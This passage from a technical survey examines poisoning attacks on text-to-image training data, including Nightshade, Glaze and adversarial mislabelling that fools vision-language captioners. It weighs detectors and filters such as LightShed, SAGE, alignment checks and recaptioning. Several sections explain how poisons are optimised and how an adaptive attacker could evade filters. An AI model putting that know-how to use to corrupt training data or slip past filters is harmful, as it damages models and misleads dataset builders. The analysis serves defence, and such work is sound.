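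The latent can also be inspected directly. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, studied images that hide a copyrighted picture in their latents. They start with a harmless base image $x_b$ and a copyrighted image $x_c$, and search for a disguise $x_d$ that minimises

$$\alpha\,D_1(x_b, x_d) + D_2\big(\mathcal{E}(x_c),\,\mathcal{E}(x_d)\big)$$

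$D_1$ measures the visible difference from the base image, $D_2$ measures the difference from the copyrighted image's latent, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. This objective is close to Nightshade's, but here the attacker wants the model to reproduce a particular picture and doesn't use captions to make the disguise.

In one test, the disguises were photographs of a water bottle with the letter "A" hidden in their latents. In another, they hid Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*. After textual inversion on three or four disguises, the model reproduced the hidden content, which confirms that training uses the content encoded in the latent even when a person sees something else in the image.

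Lu and colleagues propose to find such images in two steps. They first search for images whose latents are close to that of a known copyrighted picture, then check each match by passing it through the encoder and decoder. The search doesn't work for Nightshade, because the builder doesn't have the attacker's cat images and may not know that the destination concept is a cat. The encoder-decoder check requires neither the images nor the concept, so a builder could apply it to every image.

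A person can't compare millions of decoded pictures, but CLIP could. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the decoder and $s$ for the alignment score, a possible measure is the drop in alignment caused by encoding and decoding:

$$\Delta s = s(x, y) - s\big(\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x)),\,y\big)$$

A clean dog photograph should come back looking like the same dog, so the drop in caption fit should be close to zero. If a poison comes back looking partly like a cat, the drop should be larger. A vague caption lowers both scores, so it shouldn't cause many false alarms. Images with small text or faces might, because encoders often damage such details. Like the other suggestions here, this needs testing, but it requires no new model.

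An attacker would find it hard to avoid this check, because the decoder also produces the pictures that users eventually see. If the poisoned latents decoded to perfectly normal dogs, a model that learned to imitate them should draw normal dogs. The poisoned latents must therefore contain something that the decoder can turn into a cat, though it may be faint in each image. Several hundred poisons could each decode to a dog with a trace of cat, and the model might learn the trace because it is the one thing they all have in common. A single decoded image could then look almost normal, and only a comparison of many would reveal the pattern.

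### Starting from known poisons

Up to this point, the filters have had no examples of what they are looking for. SAGE, the detector from Han and colleagues, assumes that an expert has already checked a small number of images and found some clean and some poisoned. Each new image $i$ gets a score that is a weighted average of the experts' verdicts:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j\in G}\exp\big(\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big)\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}\exp\big(\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big)}$$

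$G$ is the set of checked images, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The features $z$ come from a network trained on a separate dataset, and $\tau$ controls how much the most similar examples dominate. SAGE doesn't fit any parameters to the checked images, so it can work with a few dozen of them without overfitting.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE against seven clean-caption attacks on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisons in every attack that needed no trigger, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so at least 48% of the discarded images were poisons, and at most about 1% of the clean images were discarded. After this filtering, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. The results are excellent, but poisons made up 1% of the data, and the model was a classifier with ten categories.

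Finding verified poisons by eye would be slow and unreliable. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons that changed an image's features but not its label. Verified Nightshade poisons are easier to get because the tool is public, so a builder can make as many as they like. Han and colleagues also found that the spread of clean examples across categories mattered more than their number. Covering the thousands of concepts in a web corpus would be difficult, but a builder who already suspects "dragon" needs only clean dragon pictures, including paintings, renderings and photographs of statues.

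With more examples, a builder can train an ordinary classifier instead. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, tested several standard classifiers on features from ImageBind, a public encoder, using 176,200 images covering three attacks. A support vector machine worked best. They trained each detector on 10% to 50% of the data, far more than the handful of examples SAGE needs.

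Both approaches depend on features that separate the poisons from clean images. SAGE's network learned to group pictures by subject, which could put a poisoned dog next to the clean dogs, as CLIP probably does. Features from the trainer's latents would be a more natural choice for Nightshade. The known poisons also have to resemble the unknown ones. In SAGE's tests, both came from the same attack on the same dataset. Nightshade images that a builder makes would help detect pictures altered with the same tool, but may help little against an attack that uses a different encoder or chooses the perturbation differently.

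## Does the perturbation leave traces in the pixels?

Nightshade's perturbation has little effect on encoders that recognise subjects, but it still changes the pixel values. Anyone with the original photograph could subtract it from the poisoned copy and see the perturbation. A dataset builder has only the copy, so they need a property that perturbed images share and ordinary images lack. Researchers have looked for one in the balance between an image's coarse and fine detail, but training neural networks on the output of the poisoning tools has so far worked much better.

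### Spatial frequency

Any greyscale image is a sum of waves, each a pattern of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times its pattern repeats across the image. A cloudless sky needs only slow waves, with a few repeats, while grass, hair and sharp edges need fast ones. The Fourier transform computes how much of each wave an image contains. For an image $g$ that is $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high,

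$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{W-1}\sum_{y=0}^{H-1} g(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i\,(ux/W+vy/H)}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of repeats across the width and the height, and $|F(u,v)|$ is the strength of that wave. The spectrum is a map of all the strengths, usually with the waves that have the fewest repeats at the centre and those with the most at the edges. It also shows the direction in which brightness changes. The brightness of a picket fence changes mostly from left to right, so its spectrum has a bright horizontal streak through the centre.

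In most pictures, a wave's strength is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. If waves with 10 repeats have a strength of 1,000, waves with 250 repeats have a strength of about 40. The optimisation that creates a poison adjusts pixel values to move the latent. Its only constraint is a limit on visible change, so it need not preserve this pattern.

Suppose a perturbation adds waves of strength 40 at every frequency, and they line up with the picture's own waves only by chance. The typical total then rises from 1,000 to 1,001 at 10 repeats, which nobody could notice, but from 40 to about 57 at 250 repeats. Fine detail is therefore the obvious place to look for a perturbation, although a real one need not be equally strong at all frequencies.

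### What Nightshade and Glaze do to the spectrum

Martin, Chan and Ma, of the University of California, Davis, examined this question for Nightshade and Glaze in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (December 2025). Glaze is an earlier tool that tries to stop models from copying an artist's style. For their spectral analysis, they used 42 pictures, half digital illustrations and half stylised 3D renderings. They compared each clean picture with versions treated with Glaze, with Nightshade, and with Nightshade followed by Glaze. They used the tools' default settings and did not compress the results.

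For each pair, they converted both pictures to greyscale and subtracted one spectrum from the other on a logarithmic scale. With $F_b$ for the clean picture and $F_p$ for the perturbed one, the difference is

$$\Delta F = \log\big(1+|F_p|\big)-\log\big(1+|F_b|\big)$$

A positive value means the perturbed picture contains more of that wave. They also averaged each spectrum over rings around the centre, which gives a single curve of strength against frequency and ignores direction. The table shows their results for one picture, a softly shaded cube.

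| Version of the cube | Difference map | Curve, compared with the clean picture |
|---|---|---|
| Glaze | Weaker slow waves, slightly stronger fast ones | Higher throughout, especially at the lowest frequencies |
| Nightshade | Nearly the same as Glaze | Higher throughout, with a larger rise at low frequencies and a sharper one at high frequencies |
| Nightshade, then Glaze | Stronger over most of the map | Larger rise at low and middle frequencies, smaller spike at high frequencies |

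For Glaze and Nightshade alone, the two columns are hard to reconcile. The gap between a perturbed curve and the clean one is, by definition, the average of the difference map over each ring. A map that shows weaker low frequencies should therefore produce a lower curve there, but the published curves are higher. Both columns show stronger high frequencies, so that finding is safer.

The paper's main spectral finding is that the changes follow the picture's dominant directions. A rendering of a hand has a star-shaped spectrum because of the direction of its shading, and Glaze's changes lay along the arms of that star. Martin and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the cube and in a drawing of a tent. They conclude that the tools rearrange structure already in the picture rather than simply adding random noise.

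That may be right, but a logarithmic difference map would show some of the picture's structure even with plain random noise. In the example above, the same noise changed a strong wave by a tenth of a percent and a weak one by about 41%. On the map, the arms of the star would stay pale while everything around them showed a gain, which is close to how the paper describes the cube after both tools. The published spectra do not include a copy of each picture with random noise of the same size, which would have shown how much of the pattern comes from the tools.

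The paper's spectral analysis consists of example maps and curves, with no detection cut-off, recall or false-positive rate. Every comparison uses the clean original, which a dataset builder would not have. The builder would have to compare a suspect image with other pictures, and a photograph of gravel differs from a flat cartoon far more than either differs from its own perturbed copy. If the changes do follow the directions in each picture, they will also vary from picture to picture, which makes a simple spectral test harder.

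The 42 pictures were probably also an easy case. Martin and colleagues mention earlier work on removing perturbations, which found that highly textured or noisy artworks hide them better than flat-shaded ones. Illustrations and renderings often have smooth surfaces, while a web crawl contains many photographs with grass, fabric and camera noise. A more informative test would run Nightshade on several thousand web photographs, measure their high-frequency content before and after, and report recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

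The paper also tries to show which parts of a picture a perturbation depends on. It blacks out one square of the clean picture at a time and measures the average difference between the result and the whole perturbed picture. Blacking out a bright square produces a large difference whatever the perturbation is, so the maps mostly record brightness. For the cube, all three treatments gave nearly identical maps that were brightest on the lit faces, and Martin and colleagues acknowledge that lighting dominates the result on smooth objects. The maps are therefore weak evidence of where the perturbation is.

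### Compression, resizing and ordinary noise

The files in that study came straight from the tools. Many websites shrink and compress uploaded images, and both steps discard fine detail.

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of some step. The steps are usually larger for high-frequency waves, because people are less likely to notice errors there. Suppose the step for one such wave is 60, its strength in the clean image is 5, and the perturbation adds 10. Both 5 and 15 round to zero, so compression erases the perturbation at that frequency. Low-frequency waves have smaller steps, so a perturbation is more likely to survive there.

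Shrinking an image removes its fastest waves. A picture 1,024 pixels wide can contain waves with up to 512 repeats across its width, and shrinking it to 512 pixels wide lowers that limit to 256. Halving both the width and the height removes three quarters of the waves in the spectrum.

Ordinary noise can make a clean image look poisoned. Film grain, speckle in dim-light photographs and the texture of scanned paper all add fine detail. A filter that flags unusually strong fine detail would flag many of these pictures and miss many poisons that a website had compressed.

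Compression can weaken the poison as well as its trace in the pixels. In textual-inversion tests by Styborski and colleagues, JPEG compression removed much, but not all, of an encoder attack's effect. Martin and colleagues also cite findings that Glaze keeps some of its effect after compression and moderate resizing.

Missing a poisoned image does no harm if compression has already disabled the poison, so a builder needs to know the detector's recall on poisons that still work after compression. That could be higher or lower than its recall before compression, because the parts of the perturbation that the detector uses may not be the parts that move the latent.

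### How LightShed finds Nightshade

LightShed, the detector that Foerster and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, doesn't need a theory of what a perturbation looks like. Anyone can run Nightshade and Glaze on their own pictures, so the group could produce as many examples as they needed and train a network on them. The method works as follows:

1. Collect clean images and run the public tool on each one. Subtracting the clean image $x$ from its protected copy $\tilde{x}$ gives the exact perturbation, $\delta=\tilde{x}-x$.
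2. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version, to produce $\delta$ when it receives only $\tilde{x}$. The encoder learns to discard the content of the picture, and the decoder learns to draw the perturbation.
3. Give the trained network an image whose history is unknown. Its output, $\hat{\delta}$, is an estimate of any perturbation in that image.
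4. Measure how much variety $\hat{\delta}$ contains, and flag the image if the result is above a cut-off.

The measure in the last step is Shannon entropy. If $q_v$ is the share of the estimate's values that equal $v$, then

$$H(\hat{\delta})=-\sum_v q_v\log_2 q_v$$

A clean image should produce a nearly blank estimate, in which almost all values are the same and the entropy is close to zero. A poisoned image should produce a textured pattern with many different values, and so a higher entropy. Martin and colleagues give a default cut-off of about 0.07. An estimate with 99% of its values identical and the other 1% sharing a second value would have an entropy of 0.08 bits, so even a slight pattern can trigger a flag.

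Papers on LightShed also describe the perturbations as "low-entropy", although high entropy triggers a flag. A perturbation has lower entropy than the photograph that contains it, and this regularity allows a network to learn it. It still has higher entropy than a blank map.

Foerster and colleagues report 99.98% recall and no false positives on Nightshade. The LightShed project page and a University of Cambridge announcement call the 99.98% figure "accuracy".

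The 99.98% recall also implies that the test included at least 4,000 poisoned images, because missing even one of a smaller number would round to a lower figure. If the test also included each poison's clean original, the $3/n$ rule would allow a true false-positive rate of up to 0.075%. At that rate, LightShed would flag about 220 of the 294,000 clean images with "dragon" in their captions, along with practically all of the 300 poisons. More than half of the flagged images would be poisons, a far higher share than any alignment or loss filter achieves. Across all 600 million images, LightShed would flag up to 450,000 clean ones.

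### Why a tool's fingerprint is easier to find than its meaning

Alignment filters look for a conflict between the picture and the caption, which a clean-caption poison is built to avoid. LightShed instead looks for the marks that a particular program leaves, whatever the picture shows. It doesn't use the caption, and it doesn't need to identify the targeted concept as a dog or the destination concept as a cat. Its training rewards it for discarding that information.

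The attacker keeps the perturbation small so that people won't notice it, but that doesn't make it hard to detect for a network trained on thousands of examples with the picture subtracted. CLIP, by contrast, is not trained to preserve such detail.

*Purify Unlearnable Examples* supports the idea that regular patterns are easier to learn.

*Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) is about images altered so that a classifier can't learn from them. Some of the attacks it covers add an identical pattern to every image in a class, and others compute a new pattern for each image. The identical patterns were much easier to reconstruct. Nightshade computes a separate perturbation for each image, so LightShed can't just memorise a single pattern. But every Nightshade image comes from the same optimisation procedure with the same kind of limit on visible change,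 so the perturbations probably have enough in common for a network to learn.

Martin and colleagues examined LightShed's internal features using another nine pictures, each in a clean version and three protected ones. The features grouped the 36 images mainly by picture, so a clean castle was closer to a poisoned castle than to any other clean image. Within each group, however, the clean and Nightshade versions were separate. This helps explain why general outlier tests struggle. The poisoned image's features differ only slightly from those of its clean version, and a detector has to learn what that difference looks like.

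The second and third layers of LightShed's encoder responded most clearly to the protected images, while many parts of the fourth and fifth hardly responded. Early layers in image networks tend to respond to edges and texture, so this is consistent with LightShed detecting texture rather than subject matter. Nine images are too few to show how consistent the pattern is.

### Other noise that triggers LightShed

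The 77.1% flag rate for Gaussian noise, which raised doubts earlier about LightShed's perfect record on clean images, comes from a larger experiment. Martin and colleagues combined six kinds of noise with six masks, which set where the noise appears, and eight levels of mask brightness, which set its strength. They added each of the 288 combinations to the same clean picture. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

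| Noise added to the picture | Flagged, out of 48 | Share | Average entropy of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightshade, then Glaze | 48 | 100% | 2.46 |
| Nightshade | 45 | 93.8% | 1.27 |
| Gaussian | 37 | 77.1% | 2.42 |
| Glaze | 24 | 50.0% | 0.91 |
| Gaussian, enlarged twofold | 20 | 41.7% | 0.16 |
| Gaussian, enlarged fourfold | 0 | 0% | 0.002 |

The 93.8% could come from 45 of 48 masked combinations but not from nine whole images, although the paper's discussion treats it as a result for Nightshade-protected images. It therefore doesn't contradict the 99.98% that Foerster and colleagues report. The masks weaken the noise, and the flag rate across all six kinds of noise was lowest at the weakest setting, at 30.6%, compared with 72.2% at medium settings.

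The Gaussian results are more troubling. Plain noise produced estimates with almost twice the average entropy of those from Nightshade noise. If clean images were as noisy as the ones in this test, the ratio of recall to false-positive rate would be 93.8 to 77.1, or about 1.2, and a flag would be almost no evidence that an image was poisoned.

Most clean web images are surely less noisy than that, and real camera noise differs from Gaussian noise added by a program. Still, a builder should measure the false-positive rate separately on grainy photographs, scans and heavily sharpened pictures. If the rate is high, they could add such pictures to the training data as clean examples, so that the network learns to return a blank estimate for them. This might reduce recall on weak perturbations.

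Enlarging the noise lowers its spatial frequency, and the flag rate fell from 77.1% to 41.7% and then to zero. LightShed therefore seems to depend on fine texture, which compression and resizing damage. Martin and colleagues describe LightShed as reconstructing perturbations well after moderate post-processing, but "moderate" could cover a wide range, and a builder would want to know recall at each common JPEG quality and image size.

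Training on compressed and resized copies of the poisoned images should help, but the builder would have to process the clean images in exactly the same way. Otherwise the network could learn to recognise the compression, score very well in tests and then wrongly flag many clean images from the web.

### New tools and new versions

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed generalises across perturbation techniques, so a single model can recognise images from several tools. The noise experiment gives builders some reason to hope that it would also detect images from a tool missing from its training data. LightShed flagged most images with Gaussian noise, even though no protection tool had produced them, so it apparently responds to a broad family of fine textures. A new tool that leaves such a texture could well trigger it, but this breadth also causes false positives on ordinary noise.

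A tool that leaves coarser patterns could escape detection. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, recommend that designers of protection tools explore low-frequency perturbations, because these may be harder to remove. Their example is VINE, a low-frequency watermark, although trimming 0.7% of the image destroyed it. A low-frequency poison would survive compression better and might resemble the enlarged noise that LightShed never flagged. It would also be easier to see and would still have to move the latent the same distance, so it might be weaker. It would be worth testing LightShed on such poisons before relying on it for long.

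An attacker could also optimise against the detector directly, by adding a penalty whenever the estimate's entropy rises above the cut-off. The LightShed project page offers the code only for research, by email request. This would hinder an attacker only slightly, because they can train a similar network from the same public tools. Commercial dataset builders would probably have to train their own version too.

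The supply of samples is a more basic limit. An attacker who writes a new tool, or modifies Nightshade to use a different encoder, can keep it private, leaving the builder with no samples to train on. Even the public tools are numerous. Pleimling and colleagues count more than 30 papers on perturbation-based image protection at leading venues since 2024, though many of these concern watermarks or face privacy rather than training-data poisoning.

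A detector for the popular tools would still be useful. Glaze and Nightshade together have almost nine million downloads, according to the University of Cambridge, so a crawler is probably more likely to collect images altered by them than by an obscure research tool. The figure counts downloads, not published images, and doesn't separate the two programs.

Pleimling and colleagues point out that people who protect an image get only one chance, because they can't update copies that others have already downloaded. The builder, however, can try again. If a new version of Nightshade defeats today's detector, the builder can train a new one and rescan the stored files. The builder would also have to keep the old detectors, since images altered with older versions will remain online.

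Pleimling and colleagues also ran one of the few later tests of LightShed. They used a model that LightShed's developers had trained for Mist, another protection tool, and found that it failed to remove Mist's perturbation effectively from pictures of cats. Detection may still have worked, because it only requires an estimate of the perturbation that isn't blank, not the accurate estimate that removal requires. The test wasn't fully independent, because Murtuza Jadliwala is an author of both papers.

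Some members of the Nightshade group disputed a similar claim in 2023, when they responded to IMPRESS, a method for removing Glaze. According to Martin and colleagues, they objected that IMPRESS works less well against carefully tuned protection and under realistic scraping conditions. The same objection could apply to LightShed, whose headline result comes from images that its developers made themselves. The developers present LightShed as a call for stronger protection tools and hope to work with artists on them. If they succeed, the 99.98% figure will be for an older version of Nightshade.

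IMPRESS also suggests a test that needs no samples of the tool. It searches for a version of the image that changes little when it passes through the latent encoder and decoder, on the assumption that perturbed images change more. A builder could measure that change directly for every image:

$$e(x)=\big\lVert x-\mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x))\big\rVert_2$$

Unlike the drop in alignment suggested earlier, this test compares pixels and ignores the caption. It would respond to a perturbation from a private tool if that perturbation disturbed the builder's own encoder. But the encoder also loses fine detail in clean pictures, so gravel, lace and small print would get high scores too. Comparing each image with others of similar texture might reduce those false alarms, and a builder could use Nightshade's public tool to measure by how much.

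## Does recaptioning remove the poison or let new poison in?

A builder can also keep an image and replace its caption with a generated one. Most builders already do this to improve their data, so any protection it gives would require no extra work. As explained earlier, recaptioning corrects dirty-caption poisons but leaves Nightshade's intact. It also gives attackers another model to target, because a successful attack on the captioner makes it write false captions.

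The table follows one image of each kind. All three attacks target the word "dog", with "cat" as the destination concept.

| Image | Web caption | New caption | Latent resembles | Training on the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-caption poison: ordinary cat photograph | "dog" | "cat" | A cat | Harmless |
| Nightshade: altered dog photograph | "dog" | "dog" | A cat | Corrupts "dog" |
| Adversarial mislabelling: altered cat photograph | "cat" | "dog" | A cat | Corrupts "dog" |

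The latent resembles a cat's in every row, so whether the pair is poisonous depends on the word the captioner uses. That word depends on what the captioner's image encoder detects, and this encoder is different from the one that produces the latent.

### Why builders rewrite captions

Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 text-to-image models and found that every documented model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 used a vision-language model to write captions. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, calls the practice an industry standard.

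*Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) gives three reasons for recaptioning. Web captions are often short, vague or wrong, so some training is wasted on working out what they refer to. Users often write long prompts, and training on long captions prepares a model better for them. Detailed captions also teach the model more per image. To check the last point, the team trained three identical small models on 130 million images, one with brief captions, one with detailed captions and one with an even mix. The model trained only on detailed captions scored highest on GenEval, which tests how well generated images match their prompts.

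Three other projects, *i1* (2026), *GPIC* (2026) and *InternVL-U* (2026), use captioners from the openly available Qwen family.

| Project | Captioner | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| *Lens* | GPT-4.1 | Detailed, about 109 words on average, for 800 million images |
| *MOSS-Image Technical Report* | Gemma 4 | Short, medium and long, mixed with web captions |
| Aubin and colleagues | Florence-2-Large, InternVL3-8B, ShareGPT4V-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Short from the first model, long from the other three |
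| *GPIC* | Qwen3-VL-4B | Tags, short, medium and long, for 100 million images |
| *i1* | A Qwen3-VL model | Five per image |
| *InternVL-U* | Qwen2.5-VL | Concise, detailed, and a special format for portraits |

None of these projects adopted recaptioning as a defence against poison. Builders would probably keep doing it even if it made poisoning somewhat easier, because it greatly improves quality.

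### What happens to a false web caption

Recaptioning protects less well against dirty-caption poisons if training still uses the web caption. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* describes training that draws the web caption 20% of the time, and a new one otherwise, when both are available. A false web caption would therefore still appear in a fifth of the draws. The attack would be harder but still possible. If its strength depends on how often training pairs a cat with the word "dog", the attacker would need five times as many images, or 2,500 to 5,000 instead of the 500 to 1,000 dirty-caption poisons that were enough in the tests by Shan and colleagues.

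False words can also get back into captions in other ways, such as through the fused captions in the first Qwen-Image model. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes "knowledge captions", which add background information to what the picture shows. If a builder takes this information from the page where the image appeared, an attacker who controls the page can influence the caption.

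### Nightshade with a new caption

Shan and colleagues tested recaptioning by replacing every caption in a poisoned dataset with one written by the captioning model BLIP, then training on the result. Nightshade's success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points, both for the model they trained from scratch and for SDXL.

BLIP often named the targeted concept or something related to it. A related word doesn't help the defender much. In the group's test on SDXL, poisoning a concept with 200 images succeeded 96% of the time for the word itself and 94% for its closest neighbours. An altered dog photograph recaptioned "a puppy on the grass" will probably still do damage.

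The test also suggests that most of the attack's effect comes from the images. Nightshade chooses captions that are about the targeted concept and little else, because these focus the training signal on one word. BLIP replaced all of these captions, and the attack was only slightly less effective.

Shan and colleagues expected this result because most captioners build on alignment models such as CLIP, whose features Nightshade barely disturbs.

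No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with a newer captioner. A more accurate one would probably not help, because it would still recognise the dog that a person sees. Longer captions could make more difference. A 109-word caption also describes the lawn, the collar and the afternoon light, so each poison may have less effect on the word "dog". But the clean dog images get long captions too, which would weaken their influence in the same way. A fairly easy test would be to recaption a few hundred Nightshade images with a current model and repeat the fine-tuning.

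Newer latent encoders are another reason to run the test again. *Lens* uses the FLUX.2 encoder, which the team describes as semantic, meaning its latents reflect a picture's content as well as its appearance. The encoder in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* also has a semantic training objective. If these latents organise pictures much as a captioner does, a perturbation that makes a dog's latent cat-like might also make the captioner write "cat", and the new pair would be harmless. This is speculation, and an attacker could try to keep the captioner's features unchanged.

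A builder could also pass the image through the trainer's latent encoder and decoder before captioning it, to try to give the captioner the same information the denoiser gets. If the caption changes from "dog" to "cat", the image deserves a closer look. This is a cruder version of the alignment-drop test suggested earlier, and a faint trace of cat might not change the caption.

### Why matching captions are no evidence of a clean image

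If an image's web caption mentions a dog but its new caption mentions a cat, the mismatch is useful evidence of a dirty-caption poison. But matching captions are almost no evidence that an image is free of Nightshade, because both captions of a poisoned dog image correctly mention a dog.

Suppose the two captions match for a share $a_p$ of the poisons and a share $a_c$ of the clean images. If the builder keeps only images with matching captions, then

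$$\frac{\text{poisons kept}}{\text{clean images kept}} = \frac{a_p}{a_c}\times\frac{\text{poisons before}}{\text{clean images before}}$$

The filter therefore reduces the proportion of poison only if poisons match less often than clean images. Nightshade's poisons probably match more often, because their captions clearly name the subject, while many clean web images have a caption such as "IMG_2041" or "our holiday", which matches nothing a captioner would write. To use invented figures, if 90% of the poisons and 60% of the clean images matched, the ratio of poison to clean images would rise by half. Any filter that favors clear captions has this problem.

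The comparison also fails against an attacker who controls the web caption and can fool the captioner. Such an attacker can caption a cat photograph "dog" and alter the image so that the captioner also writes "dog". The two wrong captions would then match.

### How adversarial mislabelling works

Wu and colleagues developed this attack for pipelines that recaption their images. The attacker starts with a photograph of the destination concept, such as a cat, and searches for a small perturbation that gives it the features of a dog photograph in the captioner's image encoder. The optimisation has the same form as Nightshade's, but it uses the captioner's encoder and swaps the roles of the cat and the dog.

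The captioner then writes a caption about a dog, and the pipeline pairs it with a picture of a cat. The text-to-image model learns from this dirty-caption pair, even though the attacker didn't have to write the caption. The perturbation doesn't need to affect the latent, so the attacker doesn't need access to the text-to-image model or its encoder.

The group tested three open captioners, LLaVA, xGen-MM (also called BLIP-3) and CogVLM, on two collections of more than 500,000 images each. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 255. They counted an image as mislabelled only if its caption named the false concept, didn't name the true one, and was closer in CLIP's features to a picture of the false concept than to one of the true concept.

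For each captioner and collection, they then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 pairs, including 125 mislabelled images for each of 25 targeted concepts. The success rate is the share of generated pictures in which a CLIP classifier did not recognise the requested concept. A clean model scores about 9%. The last column shows the result for the same images with no perturbations and with false captions added by hand.

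| Image collection | Captioner | Images mislabelled | Attack success | Success with dirty-caption poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetic | LLaVA | 73% | 92% | 88% |
| LAION-Aesthetic | BLIP-3 | 71% | 92% | 83% |
| LAION-Aesthetic | CogVLM | 72% | 88% | 87% |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | LLaVA | 89% | 90% | 86% |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | BLIP-3 | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Photo-Concept-Bucket | CogVLM | 91% | 95% | 85% |

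Wu and colleagues suggest that LAION-Aesthetic images were harder to alter because many show a single object on a plain background, which leaves less detail to hide a perturbation in. Photo-Concept-Bucket contains mostly detailed, high-resolution photographs.

The attack also worked on larger models. With CogVLM captions, it succeeded 94% of the time on SDXL and 99% on FLUX, a newer model with a different type of denoiser. This makes sense because any text-to-image model will learn from a false caption. The attack succeeded 97% of the time when the group trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs with 500 poisons per concept.

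These success rates need two qualifications. Every poison in the fine-tuning sets had already fooled the captioner, so an attacker who gets 72% of images mislabelled would have to publish about 174 to end up with 125 such poisons. Poisons also made up a quarter of each fine-tuning set, because the group attacked 25 concepts at once. The run from scratch is more realistic, but poisons still made up 2.5% of its training data, far more than anyone would expect in a web crawl.

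The attack's success rate on Stable Diffusion 2.1 was still 58% with only 25 poisons per concept, and 82% with 50. A filter that catches half of the 125 poisons would therefore leave the attack mostly effective.

Mislabelled images did better than dirty-caption poisons in every row of the table, which is somewhat surprising because the model receives a cat with the word "dog" either way. Wu and colleagues think the perturbation makes each image harder to denoise, which leads to larger training updates. They did find a higher loss on the mislabelled pairs. But the advantage was only one point on SDXL, and dirty-caption poisons did slightly better on FLUX, so the difference may not matter much for larger models.

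Changing the captioner's prompt didn't help. The group tried five prompts on CogVLM, including one that asked for the most detailed caption possible and one that told it to describe only what was visible. The captions fitted the false concept about equally well with all five. A prompt can't correct what the image encoder has already misread.

Builders may encounter such images from artists as well as vandals. Wu and colleagues have published the code for their attacks on the three open captioners and plan to release a version called Hemlock for visual artists.

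### Filtering after captioning

Adversarial mislabelling produces pictures and captions that visibly don't match, so it should be much easier to detect than Nightshade. Wu and colleagues tested four filters on CogVLM captions, using the four concept pairs for which the attack worked best. Each filter wrongly flagged 5% of clean images.

| What the filter measures | Poisons caught | Poisons left out of 125 |
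|---|---|---|
| Image quality (CLIP aesthetic score) | 6% | 117 |
| Caption quality (similarity to well-written captions) | 1% | 124 |
| Training loss | 45% | 69 |
| Image-text alignment | 100% | 0 |

Flagging images at random would catch 5%, so the image-quality filter was nearly useless, and the caption-quality filter was worse than chance. The caption-quality filter failed because the captioner writes a fluent sentence about a dog, and only comparing it with the picture shows that it's false.

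An alignment filter makes that same comparison. It caught every mislabelled image but only 47% of Nightshade's, even at twice the false-positive rate, because Nightshade's captions are true. The perfect score may be slightly inflated because the group had picked starting images that showed their concept very clearly and had asked for captions of no more than twenty words. In the tests by Shan and colleagues, the corresponding figure for ordinary dirty-caption poisons was 89%.

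Longer captions could make the filter less reliable. Aubin and colleagues found that the standard CLIP score agreed poorly with human judgements of long captions, because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens (words or parts of words), so they used LongCLIP, a version for longer text. Ordinary CLIP would usually read far enough to reach a false main subject, but not a false detail in the fourth sentence. Even a false main subject might lower the score less when the rest of a long caption is accurate.

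The filter also has to run after captioning. If it checks only the web captions, as in the first Qwen-Image pipeline, it will pass a cat photograph with the true caption "cat", and the captioner will then write "dog". *Lens* lists nine cleaning steps, none of which compares an image with its caption. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* includes a CLIP filter in its first training stage, which would help against this attack if it scores the generated captions. Builders who already run an alignment filter could get this protection by running it again after captioning.

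Under an adaptive attack, where the attacker expects the alignment filter, the filter's recall fell from 100% to 6%, about the same as flagging images at random.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they altered the copy of each image given to the captioner but trained on the original images.

| Change before captioning | Images mislabelled, basic attack | Images mislabelled, adaptive attack |
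|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% |
| Added noise | 26% | 63% |

Compression is still worth using because it is simple, leaves the training image unchanged and defeats the basic attack completely. Comparing captions before and after compression may also expose poisons. If the captioner writes "dog" for the original file and "cat" for the compressed copy, fine detail in the image probably caused the wrong caption. Wu and colleagues didn't test this comparison as a detector. It would miss most adaptive poisons, because their captions would still be false after compression. It would also miss Nightshade, because the captioner would describe those images correctly both times. There are more thorough ways to purify images before captioning, but they require far more computation.

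### Several captioners instead of one

Aubin and colleagues used four captioners because captions from a single captioner share the same patterns, and a model trained on them can do worse on unusual prompts. Using several captioners might also help against mislabelling, provided the attacker can't fool all of them at once.

Wu and colleagues tested a method that Nvidia uses for its SANA model. Three captioners each describe the image, and the pipeline picks one description, with some preference for high alignment scores. The results depended heavily on how strong that preference was.

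| How the pipeline picks a caption | Images mislabelled | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest alignment score | 99% | 84% |
| As randomly as the method allows | 38% | 60% |

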